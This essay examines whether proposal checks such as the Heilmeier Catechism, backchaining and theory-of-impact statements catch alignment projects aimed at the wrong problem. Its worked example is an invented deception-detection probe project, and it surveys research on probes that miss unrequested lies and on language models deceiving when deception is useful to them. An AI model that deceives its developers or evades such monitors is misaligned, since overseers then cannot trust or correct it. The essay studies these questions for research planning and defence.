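# Research-proposal catechisms and theory-of-impact checks in AI alignment: how they work and whether they catch projects aimed at the wrong problem

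## Solving the wrong problem, and the checks meant to prevent it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee this behaviour from the systems now working as agents. Some of the projects open to alignment researchers are mis-specified, meaning that they could fully succeed on their own terms and still leave the intended problem unsolved.

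Funders and colleagues have several ways to look for this fault before the work begins. They can ask the researcher a fixed list of questions, ask for a plan that works backward from success, ask for a written account of how the result would reduce risk, or have the team imagine that the project has already failed. These exercises take time, and a researcher can complete any of them without thinking very hard. Their value depends on how often they lead people to stop or change a project aimed at the wrong problem, instead of filling in the answers and carrying on as before.

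### The error of the third kind

Statisticians have an older name for solving the wrong problem, an "error of the third kind". In a drug trial, an error of the first kind (a false positive) is concluding that the drug works when it does not, and an error of the second kind (a false negative) is missing a real effect. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, giving "the right answer to the wrong problem", which doesn't help the person who needed the answer.

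In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to know how the sizes of certain particles were distributed. He brought a statistician nineteen numbers, explained that his method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution cut off at that point. The statistician, who was busy, gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions. It answered the question, and both men "went away happy".

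The engineer had actually let the particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage of them exceeded a given diameter, so the nineteen numbers were not a sample of particles. The waiting time determined the diameters, and the percentages were the observations. Such data called for probit analysis, a different technique, and the cut-off hardly mattered. The mistake came to light only because one of the engineer's figures fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint, so he went back to ask again.

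Kimball attributed most errors of the third kind to poor communication, because the question a client asks often has little to do with the client's real problem. He also noted that people hear only about the errors that somebody corrected, so nobody knows how many remain.

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as a probability: the chance that somebody's solution answers a different problem from the one that needed solving. They analysed it by asking how the value of a situation changes as one describes the problem in different ways. This definition gives the third error a probability, like the other two, but that probability can't be estimated in the same way. A statistician can work out the risk of a false positive from the assumptions of the test, and the risk of a false negative once somebody names the size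 of effect worth finding. To estimate the third risk, somebody has to think of rival descriptions of the problem, which can't be derived from the data.

### Why the error is hard to see from inside

Homelessness is one of three public health subjects to which Schwartz and Carpenter applied the term. Investigators who compare homeless people with housed people in the same city learn what makes one person more likely than another to lose a home. But if they wanted to explain why homelessness was higher in one decade than in another, this comparison may miss a cause that affected everyone in the city, such as a general rise in rents. Their original question would then remain unanswered even if the sampling and analysis were faultless.

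The statistics magazine Significance quotes a remark attributed to the statistician George Box that helps explain how a whole team can fail to notice it is solving the wrong problem. Box distinguished the big approximation, made in turning the problem one wants to solve into one that can be stated formally, from the small approximation, made in solving the formal problem. Almost everything a team measures about its own work (accuracy, sample size, margins of error) concerns the small approximation. A referee who accepts the formal problem and checks the solution will miss the mistake too.

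Professional training has a similar effect, because people who are good at a method tend to find problems that fit it. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* argues that many statisticians pursue mathematically tractable questions instead of the ones researchers need answered. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes a similar habit among management consultants: an industrial engineer who visits a troubled organisation will see a poor flow of materials or a badly designed interface between workers and machines, while other specialists will see the kinds of faults their own fields deal with.

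### An invented proposal

The following proposal is invented, and later sections apply each check to it.

A team wants to detect deception by a language model from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. The team will instruct the model to state some facts truthfully and others falsely, record the activations, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The team will call the project a success if the classifier correctly sorts 95% of new statements of the same kind.

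The intended problem is a model that deceives for its own ends, such as by hiding its abilities during a safety test so that its developers will release it. The work instead solves the problem of detecting falsehoods that somebody told the model to produce.

The proposal is realistic. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of honest and deceptive instructions as the standard training data for detectors of this type, which researchers call probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. The experimenter places a factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the same statement after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The experimenter then trains a simple statistical classifier to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement,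 so strictly speaking the classifier learns to recognise the effect of an instruction. The experimenter leaves out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement so that the classifier cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true.

Work of this kind does well by its own measures. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best probes separated deceptive from non-deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same type of data, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive reply above a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

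Lie-detection probes can fail when the type of deception changes. The standard instruction-trained probe of Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. These figures come from one fairly small model, but other groups have found similar failures and part of the reason for them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as the sum of 7 and 6, with an instruction to answer in square brackets. They then presented the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as the truthful ones, apparently because they had learned to track obedience to instructions, which correlated with truth in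 their training data.

Models also differ in how readily they deceive without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a deception rate of about 9% in one condition when lying was merely useful to it, and 88% when the prompt asked for deception. The rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 53% and 86%.

The invented classifier could still work. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on instructed deception in one model and tested them on unrequested deception. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893, close to the 0.934 of probes trained on unrequested deception. Probes that also had to classify the type of deception did much worse, correctly labelling only 16% of the unrequested fabrications. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (2026) reports a more encouraging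 result, that probes trained on a far larger collection of deceptive examples can outperform monitors with access only to a model's actions. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that every activation-based detector they tried performed much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs that the experimenters had verified.

Even these tests may not measure the intended problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in somebody else to bring about some outcome. A model that plays a liar on request may not be attempting this, much as an actor says false things without trying to fool the audience. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They accept that detectors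 trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but researchers can't assume this.

So the invented team could reach its 95% target whether or not the classifier catches a scheming model, and its plan includes no way to find out which is true. That makes the proposal mis-specified, even if the classifier later turns out to work.

### Four checks

The Heilmeier Catechism is a list of questions that George Heilmeier required the proposers of every new programme to answer when he directed DARPA, the American defence research agency, in the mid-1970s. The questions include what the proposers are trying to do and what difference success would make.

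A second approach starts from a theory of victory, a specific account of how a problem gets solved. In backchaining, the researcher works backward from the solved problem, repeatedly asking what must be true just before each step, until they reach work that somebody could start now.

A theory of impact, which funders often call a theory of change, is an explanation of how a project's output would reduce risk. For the deception classifier, it would have to include who would run the classifier, on which models, and what they would do when it raised an alarm.

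In a premortem, the team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. It does this before the work starts, while the plan is still easy to change.

### What a useful check would have to do

All four can be treated as screening tests that pick out proposals for closer examination. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 30 are mis-specified and 70 are sound, and a check flags 60% of the mis-specified proposals and 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are illustrative; for the reason Kimball gave, nobody knows the true ones. The check would flag 18 mis-specified proposals and 7 sound ones, so 72% of its 25 flags would be correct. It would miss the other 12 mis-specified proposals.

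A ritual check, by contrast, is one whose answers have no effect on what the funder pays for, changes or stops. It will still flag some proposals, perhaps because the applicant left a box empty or exceeded the word limit, but these faults may have nothing to do with the choice of problem. If the check flags 20% of each group, it flags 6 of the 30 mis-specified proposals and 14 of the 70 sound ones.

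| | Mis-specified proposals flagged (of 30) | Sound proposals flagged (of 70) | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative check | 18 | 7 | 25 | 72% |
| Ritual check | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |

The 30% in the last row is simply the base rate, the share of mis-specified proposals in the whole pile. The funder could have drawn 20 proposals from a hat and expected the same result. In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of mis-specified proposals that the check flags and f the share of sound ones, then the proportion of correct flags is

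s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

When s equals f, this reduces to p, and a flag carries no information. The number of proposals a check sends back therefore doesn't show whether the check is useful. To judge that, we need to know whether it sends back mis-specified proposals more often than others.

The base rate also matters. If only 10 of the 100 proposals were mis-specified, the informative check would flag 6 of them along with 9 sound ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. A pass is also weaker reassurance than it looks. In the original example, 12 of the 75 proposals that pass are mis-specified. That is 16%, about half the rate among all 100 proposals.

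A check that discriminates well can still be ritual by the definition above because of what happens after the review. For example, a reviewer might correctly pick out those 18 proposals and write a sharp comment on each, but the funder might still pay for all 100 unchanged.

When somebody acts on a correct flag, one of three things can happen. The funder may stop the project and spend the money elsewhere. The team may redirect the project, which for the deception proposal could mean collecting cases in which a model deceives because it has an incentive to, although Smith and colleagues give reasons to expect that to be hard. Or the team may keep its plan and test it better, by adding a set of unrequested deceptions and saying beforehand what score on that set would count as failure. Even a modest change can help. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which obeying the instruction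 meant giving the false answer, and their new probe scored 0.976 at telling true replies from false ones when the model was playing a character with false beliefs. Playing such a character is still some way from strategic deception, but the added examples remove one known way for a probe to learn the wrong thing.

The checks can also stop sound work. If the funder in the example refuses every flagged project, it avoids 18 wasted projects and loses 7 good ones. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if a good project is worth less than about two and a half times what a wasted one costs (18 divided by 7), not counting the hours spent on 100 sets of answers. That condition could easily fail in a field where a few projects might matter far more than the rest. If a flag leads instead to a second conversation or an extra experiment, the seven sound teams lose some time but keep their projects.

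## The Heilmeier Catechism, question by question

When Heilmeier took over DARPA in late 1974, the director had to sign a "DARPA order" before any project got its money, and some of his predecessors had stopped reading these orders. Heilmeier recalled in an interview for DARPA (2007) that he read and commented on every one. He and his staff also criticised one another's projects, and they agreed to routinely ask a fixed set of questions. They called it the Catechism, after the question-and-answer summaries that churches use to teach doctrine.

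DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency's own page on the subject, lists eight questions:

1. What are you trying to do? (The answer must contain "absolutely no jargon".)
2. How do people tackle this at present, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
4. "Who cares?" If you succeed, what difference will it make?
5. What risks does the project run?
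6. How much will it cost?
7. How much time will it need?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

Heilmeier's 2007 wording was more specific in two places. Instead of "Who cares?", he had proposers assume success "beyond your wildest dreams" and explain what difference it would make to national security. A reviewer who asks this sets aside whether the project will work and considers only whether its success would matter, which is very close to looking for a mis-specified project. The published wording leaves out national security, so proposers can choose which problem to measure the difference against. Heilmeier also asked whether the team had a plan for reducing the risks, while under the published list proposers only have to say what the risks are.

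Other versions differ in length. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism* has seven questions because it merges cost and time. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* reports that Jason Matheny added a question about how people might misperceive or misuse a programme when he directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. That would bring the standard eight to nine. ARPA-H, the American government's counterpart for health research, had ten in *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), including Matheny's and one about equal access, but went back to eight in *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026). Both guides explain what the agency wants from each answer, so they are more useful than the bare list for working out what the questions can catch.

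### What each question can expose

The first question tests whether the proposers can name a result. It exposes projects that are only an activity, such as studying a topic or applying a favourite method to it. ARPA-H asks for one sentence on the health problem and one on what the team will have produced by the end, and warns applicants against "a solution in search of a problem". An evasive answer describes the method or names an aim so broad ("making AI safe") that almost any project would serve it.

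The second question lets a reviewer check whether the team knows the existing work and can explain why it falls short. A weak answer leaves out that explanation. ARPA-H gives an example of poor reasoning in which the applicant claims that the problem remains because nobody is using the applicant's technology. This defines the limit of current practice as the absence of the proposed project, so the project would overcome it by definition.

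Question 3 is about feasibility, and it can reveal that a team is repeating an approach that has already failed. ARPA-H applicants have to explain why their idea was impossible five years ago. They also can't just promise to use AI to discover new therapies; they must describe the class of method, the data it needs and how its results would lead to the solution. A team evades the question if it calls its approach novel without explaining why the novelty should help.

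"Who cares?" tests whether anyone's situation would change if the project worked. It can expose a project whose results nobody would use even if it fully succeeded, so ARPA-H asks for the names of likely users and of organisations that might take the result further. People usually evade the question by arguing that the problem is important. Most alignment researchers could write a convincing page on the dangers of deceptive AI without mentioning what their own result would do about them.

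An evasive answer to the question about risks lists problems any project could have, such as a colleague leaving or computing costs going up. A good answer would identify the assumption most likely to make the project fail. But proposers tend to read the question as being only about failure to meet objectives, and in ARPA-H's guide it is worded that way, as a question about the main reasons the programme might not achieve its objectives. A project aimed at the wrong problem can achieve all its objectives, so the team can answer honestly and completely without mentioning that fault. The version on ARPA-H's *Program Manager Application* page also covers risks the programme itself may create, but these are risks of harm, and a project that solves the wrong problem may do no harm.

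The questions about cost and time test whether the plan is in proportion to the goal. A round total with no breakdown is an evasive answer, and so is a duration that matches the longest grant available. Neither question alone reveals much about the choice of problem, but a cost breakdown can show what a team really considers difficult. If a team claims that realistic examples of deception are the crux of its project but sets aside only 2% of its budget to collect them, a reviewer should be suspicious.

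The question about exams checks whether anyone could tell if the project had worked. It exposes vague aims, and evasive answers such as "some papers", "a workshop" or "an improved understanding" are easy to recognise. ARPA-H wants criteria that someone can objectively mark as met or not, preferably with validation by an independent third party. A numerical target doesn't guarantee a meaningful test, since a team can pick one it already knows it will hit.

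### Putting the questions to the deception classifier

The team in the invented proposal wants to detect models that deceive for their own ends. It plans to train a classifier on lies that it instructed a model to produce. The table gives a weak and a strong answer to each question. The answers and their figures are also invented.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aim | We will study how language models represent deception. | We will build a tool that warns developers when a model is misleading them in order to pass a safety test. |
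| 2. Present practice | Nobody has trained this kind of classifier on this model. | Testers judge a model by what it writes, and it can fake that. Existing classifiers catch lies that somebody requested but often fail on other kinds. |
| 3. What is new | We will use a newer model and a larger dataset. | We will collect lies that nobody requested, and add examples in which obeying the instruction means telling the truth. Earlier classifiers confused lying with obedience or disobedience. |
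| 4. Who cares? | Deceptive AI could do enormous harm. | A developer who saw a warning would delay the release and investigate. Without the tool, the same developer would release the model. |
| 5. Risks | Computing may cost more than we expect. | The classifier may recognise the instruction and not the deceit. We will test for this in the second month, and stop if we can't fix it. |
| 6. Cost | Two salaries and some computing time. | Half the budget pays for collecting unrequested lies and checking that they really are lies. |
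| 7. Time | One year. | Four months to collect the examples, then a decision on whether to go on, then eight months for the rest. |
| 8. Exams | The classifier correctly sorts 95% of new statements of the same kind. | Mid-term: it catches 80% of unrequested lies while flagging at most 1% of honest replies. Final: it does as well on models that another group has secretly trained to hide an ability. |

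The strong answers describe a different and more expensive project. The original team has no plan to collect unrequested lies, so it couldn't give these answers just by writing better. If the questions work here, they do so by making the team redesign the project or admit to a smaller aim. Even the strong final exam is imperfect, because a model trained to hide an ability may not be hiding it for reasons of its own, a difficulty Smith and colleagues raised about evidence of strategic deception.

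### How a mis-specified project gets through

Suppose the team gives the strong answers to questions 1 and 4 and the weak answer to question 8. Each looks good by itself, because the aim is important and concrete and the exam includes a number that anyone could check.

The team states the intended problem in its answer to question 4 and the measured one in its answer to question 8, but nothing on DARPA's list makes it explain how the two are connected. The reviewer has to compare the answers and check whether the project could pass its final exam without making the difference claimed under question 4. The classifier project clearly could, because the classifier could reach 95% by recognising the instruction to lie. The comparison takes a minute or two, but a reviewer who scores each answer separately and adds up the marks will never make it.

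Vincent Sabio, a former DARPA programme manager, told The Learning Agency that the gap comes earlier, in the first question, which asks about goals but doesn't require anyone to state the problem. A programme can therefore drift and achieve something that doesn't solve it. He would add a question about what problem the team is trying to solve, and ARPA-H's first question already includes one. This would help a team that has never thought about its problem, but it wouldn't catch the deception team, which can name the right problem and has gone wrong by choosing a test that measures something else.

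ARPA-H's 2026 guide goes further, instructing applicants that their success metrics should demonstrate that the team is overcoming the limitations described under question 2. The answer to question 2 has to explain why current approaches aren't solving the problem stated under question 1. The 2023 guide also had this second requirement, but only suggested that figures from question 2 could be used to build the exams. Applicants who follow the 2026 instructions therefore have to connect the problem to the limitation, and the limitation to the exam.

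The chain would catch one version of the deception proposal. If the team writes under question 2 that current methods miss models that hide their abilities, then a score on requested lies clearly doesn't show that anyone has overcome this limitation. But the team could write that current classifiers sort only 90% of requested lies correctly. A target of 95% would then match the limitation, and the mismatch would be between the answers to questions 1 and 2. A reviewer would still have to compare answers, but a gap may be easier to see because the answers are next to each other.

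Timing is also a problem. ARPA-H uses the questions to assess people who want to become programme managers. Its guide tells candidates to spend 99% of their one-page first application on the first four questions and to develop the last four only if they advance. First-round reviewers therefore see the intended problem without the exam, so they can't remove many of the proposals whose fault is in the exam. Deferring the last four questions is a sensible way to save effort, and the agency can still compare the problem with the exam before it launches a programme.

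The exams may also cause some of the substitutions they ought to reveal. A team that wants a clear pass or fail needs test cases with known answers. It has them for requested lies, because the experimenters wrote the instructions, but if Smith and colleagues are right, it has none for strategic deception. A team that takes question 8 seriously therefore has a reason to switch to requested lies, and that reason grows stronger the harder the funder presses for objective numbers. I think funders should keep the exams, but they could accept a less clear-cut exam on the intended problem, or a clear-cut one on requested lies if the team also explains what passing it would leave unknown.

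Heilmeier seems to have relied on conversation to find faults of this sort. When the interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, he didn't remember, and replied that it would be better to ask how many had changed because of the discussions. He gave no figure for that either. Former DARPA manager Steven Buchsbaum similarly called the list a "useful conversation starter", and Joshua Elliott, another former manager, thought its purpose was to make people revise their ideas. If they are right, much of the value comes from a reviewer who reads the whole set of answers and argues about them, and an organisation that copies the eight questions onto a form may still lack such a reviewer.

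### Whether the ban on jargon exposes substitution

A technical term can hide the fact that a project has swapped one problem for another. In the deception proposal, "deceptive statement" means a statement the model produced after being told to lie. If the team had to write out that definition every time, even a reader with no background in machine learning would probably ask what it had to do with a model that lies for its own reasons. On this view, the ban on jargon is the catechism's best defence against projects aimed at the wrong problem.

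But "deception" and "lie" aren't jargon, so a team that obeyed the rule would probably write that it was building a lie detector for AI. ARPA-H wants this sort of answer when it tells candidates to explain the aim as they would to a family member, but that answer is more misleading than the technical version. A specialist who read "a linear probe for instructed deception" would know from the word "instructed" what was missing. ARPA-H also tells candidates to leave the details of the approach out of their first answer, and in this proposal those details reveal the substitution.

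Heilmeier recalled seeing something similar when he arrived at DARPA. Artificial intelligence had "the right name" and the right "bumper sticker", but he didn't think it was contributing to national security. The name used ordinary words that anybody could understand, and it suggested great potential.

So the ban on jargon helps when a technical word hides the gap, but it can make matters worse when an everyday word does. The ban would do more good if funders applied it to the exams. In plain language, the deception team's final exam is whether a computer program can usually tell if we ordered the model to lie. Someone who had just read the answer to question 4 would not be satisfied with that. DARPA's published list applies the ban only to the first question, but in the interview Heilmeier mentioned it before reciting the whole list, so he may have meant it to cover every answer.

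### The objection from exploratory research

The catechism suits projects with a known goal. Researchers doing exploratory work often can't predict how long it will take, what it will cost or what they will find, and an exam set in advance may test for the wrong thing. In 1911 the physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes was measuring the electrical resistance of very cold mercury when the resistance suddenly disappeared. He could not honestly have given superconductivity as his answer to "what difference will it make?" before he started. Abraham Flexner and Robbert Dijkgraaf make a general case for research driven by curiosity, which the Institute for Advanced Study summarises as the claim that such research is an essential seed of revolutionary technologies. A funder who insisted on good answers to all eight questions might reject this kind of work or lead researchers to invent answers.

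The best reply is that a team can answer in terms of what it will learn. Physicists before 1911 disagreed about whether a metal's resistance would vanish, level off or rise as the temperature approached absolute zero. Kamerlingh Onnes could have proposed to find out, explained that nobody had measured it at such low temperatures, and named as his exam a reading accurate enough to rule out some of the theories. He could have given these answers without predicting that he would discover superconductivity. A team can give cost and time as ranges, or give a cost for the first six months, followed by a decision about whether to continue. ARPA-H leaves some room for this in its guide, where it asks candidates to consider, among other things, what people could still learn if the programme missed its objective.

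I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but a researcher can answer the questions and still not get funded. Heilmeier told the Secretary of Defense that he would focus on six "silver bullets", by which he meant advances such as an entirely new capability or roughly ten times the performance for the same price. ARPA-H also asks whether an improvement is 2% or tenfold. A proposal to settle a disagreement among theorists will seem like a small advance next to a proposal for an aircraft invisible to radar, even if both include proper answers to every question.

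This competition also gives exploratory researchers a reason to inflate their aims, which can make a sound project mis-specified. Suppose the deception team started out curious about whether requested lies leave a consistent trace in a model's activations. Scoring 95% on new statements of the same kind is a reasonable exam for that purpose. But when the team has to answer "Who cares?", it decides that curiosity won't win a grant and writes that the classifier will catch scheming models. The experiment hasn't changed, but it no longer fits its stated purpose. Funders who want honest answers to question 4 have to be willing to fund some projects with modest aims.

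Christian Macedonia, another former DARPA manager, would let proposers argue that their programme should be exempt from the framework. That protects unusual ideas, but teams with bad answers could also use it to avoid the questions, so a reviewer would have to judge the argument for exemption as carefully as the answers it replaced. John Garofolo, who ran strategic planning for a laboratory at the American standards agency NIST, suggested a better addition in a comment on The Learning Agency's article. He would ask what the consequences would be if nobody pursued the idea. He called this question extremely important, including for fundamental research and for work on testing and measurement. The curious version of the deception team could truthfully answer that other groups would go on training detectors on requested lies without knowing what those detectors had learned.

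Heilmeier's dispute with AI researchers ended with DARPA continuing to fund some basic research, while the researchers also took on nearer-term military problems.

### Who uses the questions now

DARPA says it relies on the catechism to think through "every proposed research program", and *The Heilmeier Catechism* (Shortridge, 2024), a video made for the agency, presents the same questions. A programme here is larger than a research project. Peter Highnam of DARPA told a committee of the British Parliament (record reproduced by Parallel Parliament) that a programme manager frames a programme with the Heilmeier questions and gets approval to launch it before the agency announces the competition that research teams enter. An ARPA-H programme can cost between $50 million and $150 million and usually lasts three to five years.

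At DARPA, the manager who answers the questions chooses a problem for other people to work on. An exam that measures the wrong thing could misdirect several teams at once, so it is worth paying somebody to argue over each answer. An alignment researcher who applies for a year's salary has usually chosen both the problem and the method. The same questions make sense at that scale, but a funder with hundreds of small applications can't give each one the attention Heilmeier gave a DARPA order.

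Few alignment funders seem to use the catechism by name. The clearest exception is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate for the benefit of all. Its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* recommend that applicants consider the catechism while they write, as part of the advice to describe methods concretely, because reviewers can't judge a plan that is too vague. The foundation covers the purpose of the work separately, under the path to impact. It reports that one of the most common failings in otherwise well-written proposals is that reviewers can't see why the project would matter to society. Instead of the catechism, MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, has its participants write a theory of change and a list of likely failure modes.

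## Working backward from a theory of victory

The Heilmeier questions apply once someone has a proposal. Backchaining can start earlier, while a researcher is still deciding what to work on, but it requires a description of success to work back from. A theory of victory provides one. The phrase comes from warfare, where it means an account of what winning would look like and, broadly, how to get there.

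A theory of victory is easy to confuse with a theory of impact, which starts from a project's output. A theory of impact for the deception classifier follows the effects of the finished classifier until some risk goes down. It could be right even if nobody knew how to solve the problem of deceptive AI as a whole. A theory of victory starts with the whole problem solved and has to cover everything that led there, including laws, business decisions and other people's research. It may have no place for a lie detector, which the team would want to know before spending a year on one.

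### Three theories of victory for AI governance

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, splits a theory of victory into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. An acceptable endgame keeps the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI negligible for at least several hundred years and leaves people free to choose a different future later. The strategy has to be plausible and specify what people should do. Hoping that AI progress will hit an unforeseen technical barrier fails the second requirement.

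The group describes three candidates:

| Theory | Endgame | Strategy | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody develops AI beyond a set threshold. | Governments agree to stop and jointly control access to computing power. | It needs unprecedented coordination, and every party has strong reasons to break the agreement. |
| "AI Leviathan" | One well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone else from building a rival. | The first developer imposes this alone, or several developers agree to it. | Nobody has settled who should build it or how to make it serve everyone, and a mistake could be permanent. |
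| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones. | Governments pay for defensive technology and discourage or ban offensive technology. | Companies follow profit, and people often can't tell in advance which side a technology will help. |

The history of nuclear weapons shows why the endgame and the strategy should be judged separately. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell proposed giving an international authority sole control of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he hoped to reach it through voluntary federation, while Russell thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly to impose one, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary. Once the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Russell's strategy was no longer possible, although his endgame was as attractive as before. Similarly, the first developer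 of advanced AI would have to impose a Leviathan before rivals caught up.

Convergence Analysis considers all three theories plausible, but a Leviathan only if somebody has solved the technical problem of controlling it. It thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory than alone. It wants a theory of victory to hold up under different assumptions, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive, so a good one will probably be a set of conditional plans. The group doesn't choose between the three, and suggests that while none is clearly best, people might prefer work that supports several.

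A reliable detector of strategic deception would easily meet that standard. The builders of a Leviathan would want to know whether it was deceiving them, governments would want similar evidence before lifting a moratorium, and the detector is a defensive technology. The team behind the invented proposal could truthfully write all of this and still plan to train a classifier on lies the model was told to tell. A theory of victory for all of AI governance is too coarse to expose a fault in a one-year project. To find such a fault, the team needs an account, in small steps, of how one narrower problem gets solved.

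### Backchaining in practice

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the end as something an observer could check.
2. List what must be true just before it.
3. Do the same for each new item, until you reach something that a person could start on now.
4. Estimate how likely each item is, assuming that everything before it in time has gone well, and mark the least likely one.

The deception team might produce this chain, which runs backward from success to the present:

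1. A developer holds back a model that deceived it during a safety test.
2. The developer ran the classifier on that model and believed the warning.
3. The classifier works on the developer's new model.
4. The classifier recognises lies that a model tells for its own ends.
5. The classifier recognises lies that somebody told a model to produce.

The substitution happens between items 4 and 5, where the team wrote down something it knew how to do instead of what must be true just before item 4. The chain still looks complete because the team can start on item 5 tomorrow. But a classifier could pass item 5 and fail item 4, much as the probe of Natarajan and colleagues caught requested lies but missed lies told under pressure. Item 5 also isn't necessary for item 4, since a team could in principle train a classifier only on lies that nobody requested.

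The answer would be either that someone has collected lies that models told for their own ends and confirmed them as such, or that someone has good evidence that classifiers trained on other lies also work on these. Smith and colleagues give reasons to think that collecting and confirming such lies will be hard. The team could at least begin to study whether the classifiers carry over, using a small set of lies that models told without being asked to.

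Backchaining has an advantage over the Heilmeier questions here. With DARPA's list, a reviewer has to notice that the answers to questions 4 and 8 describe different problems. Backchaining requires the team to state the claim that connects the two problems and estimate its probability. A team that spends a few minutes on that estimate will probably see the difficulty.

But the third step also puts pressure on the team to make the substitution, because the team has to keep going until it reaches something that somebody could start now. When the item that really comes next isn't feasible yet, the team will be tempted to replace it with a slightly different one that is. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a guide for junior researchers, recommends making a hard problem manageable by asking a simpler question or studying a simpler system. Both are sensible, and much good research begins that way. The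 deception team did the first by asking about requested lies. Its mistake was to leave out some reason to expect that the answer to the simpler question will help with the original problem. If the team adds that reason to the chain as a separate item, other people can challenge it.

### The arithmetic of chains

A plan works only if every link holds, so its chance of success is the product of the links' probabilities. If a plan has five links and each has a 0.8 probability of holding, the plan has a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, probability of working. At 0.7 per link, that falls to about 0.17. A team can therefore be fairly confident in every link and still expect the plan to fail.

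The calculation is valid only if each figure is conditional on the earlier links. Writing L₁ for the first link in time and L₅ for the last,

P(all five) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(L₅ given L₁ to L₄).

Suppose half of all developers take deception seriously and would both run the classifier and act on its warnings, while the rest would do neither. Each link has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But every developer who runs the classifier also acts on it, so the second probability should be 1 and the correct answer is 0.5. Multiplying can also give too high an answer, since a developer in a hurry might run the classifier because it is quick and then ignore its warnings to save time.

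The number of links depends partly on how finely someone divides the plan. Ten links with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11, so a critic could make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into many small links and assigning 0.8 to each out of habit. If the links really are smaller, most of them should be assigned higher probabilities.

Pursuing several plans for the same goal raises the total chance of success. If three independent plans each have a 0.33 chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67³, or about 0.70. The plans are rarely independent, though. Three different detectors might all depend on the developer acting on a warning. If that final link has a probability of 0.8 and the four links before it are separate for each detector, the total falls to about 0.64, and adding more detectors could never raise it above 0.8.

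It matters a great deal which link a team works on. If four links each have a probability of 0.8 and a fifth has 0.2, their product is about 0.08. Raising the weakest link to 0.4 doubles the product to 0.16, while raising one of the others to 1, the maximum, brings it only to 0.10. If the weak link in the deception chain is the step from requested lies to a model's own lies, then raising the score on requested lies from 95% to 99% does almost nothing for the plan.

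A low product doesn't by itself make a project mis-specified. Suppose a team studies only whether classifiers that detect requested lies also detect unrequested ones. The team can't make developers heed warnings, but if its stated aim is to find out whether that one link holds, it can fully solve the problem it set out to solve.

The same arithmetic applies to a comparison by Convergence Analysis, which writes that an AI Leviathan isn't worth building if the first advanced AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. Suppose these chances are 30% and 10%. By this rule, the Leviathan wouldn't be worth building, even though the AI would have a 70% chance of avoiding bad goals and the moratorium only a 10% chance of succeeding. The comparison should instead be between the two plans' chances of success. The Leviathan plan's chance is below 70%, because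 other steps in the plan could also fail, but it could still be above 10%.

### Wentworth's road trip

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of this planning to do before starting work. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, takes a demanding position in *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*. In his story, seven friends need to plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without online maps. Alice works on the main difficulty, choosing the principal route, while the others try to help. She eventually settles on I-5.

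One friend plans a stretch along the coast between Monterey and San Luis Obispo, which I-5 avoids completely. Another, the Forward Chainer, starts at the car park and looks for roads going south, but the quickest route begins by going east. The Backward Chainer starts from the hotel and looks for roads going north and a little west, which also proves useless. Someone else finds a petrol station in the wrong place. Only two of the helpers contribute anything. One buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. The other notices that there are only a couple of easy passes through the mountains north of Los Angeles and works out how to reach the hotel from each.

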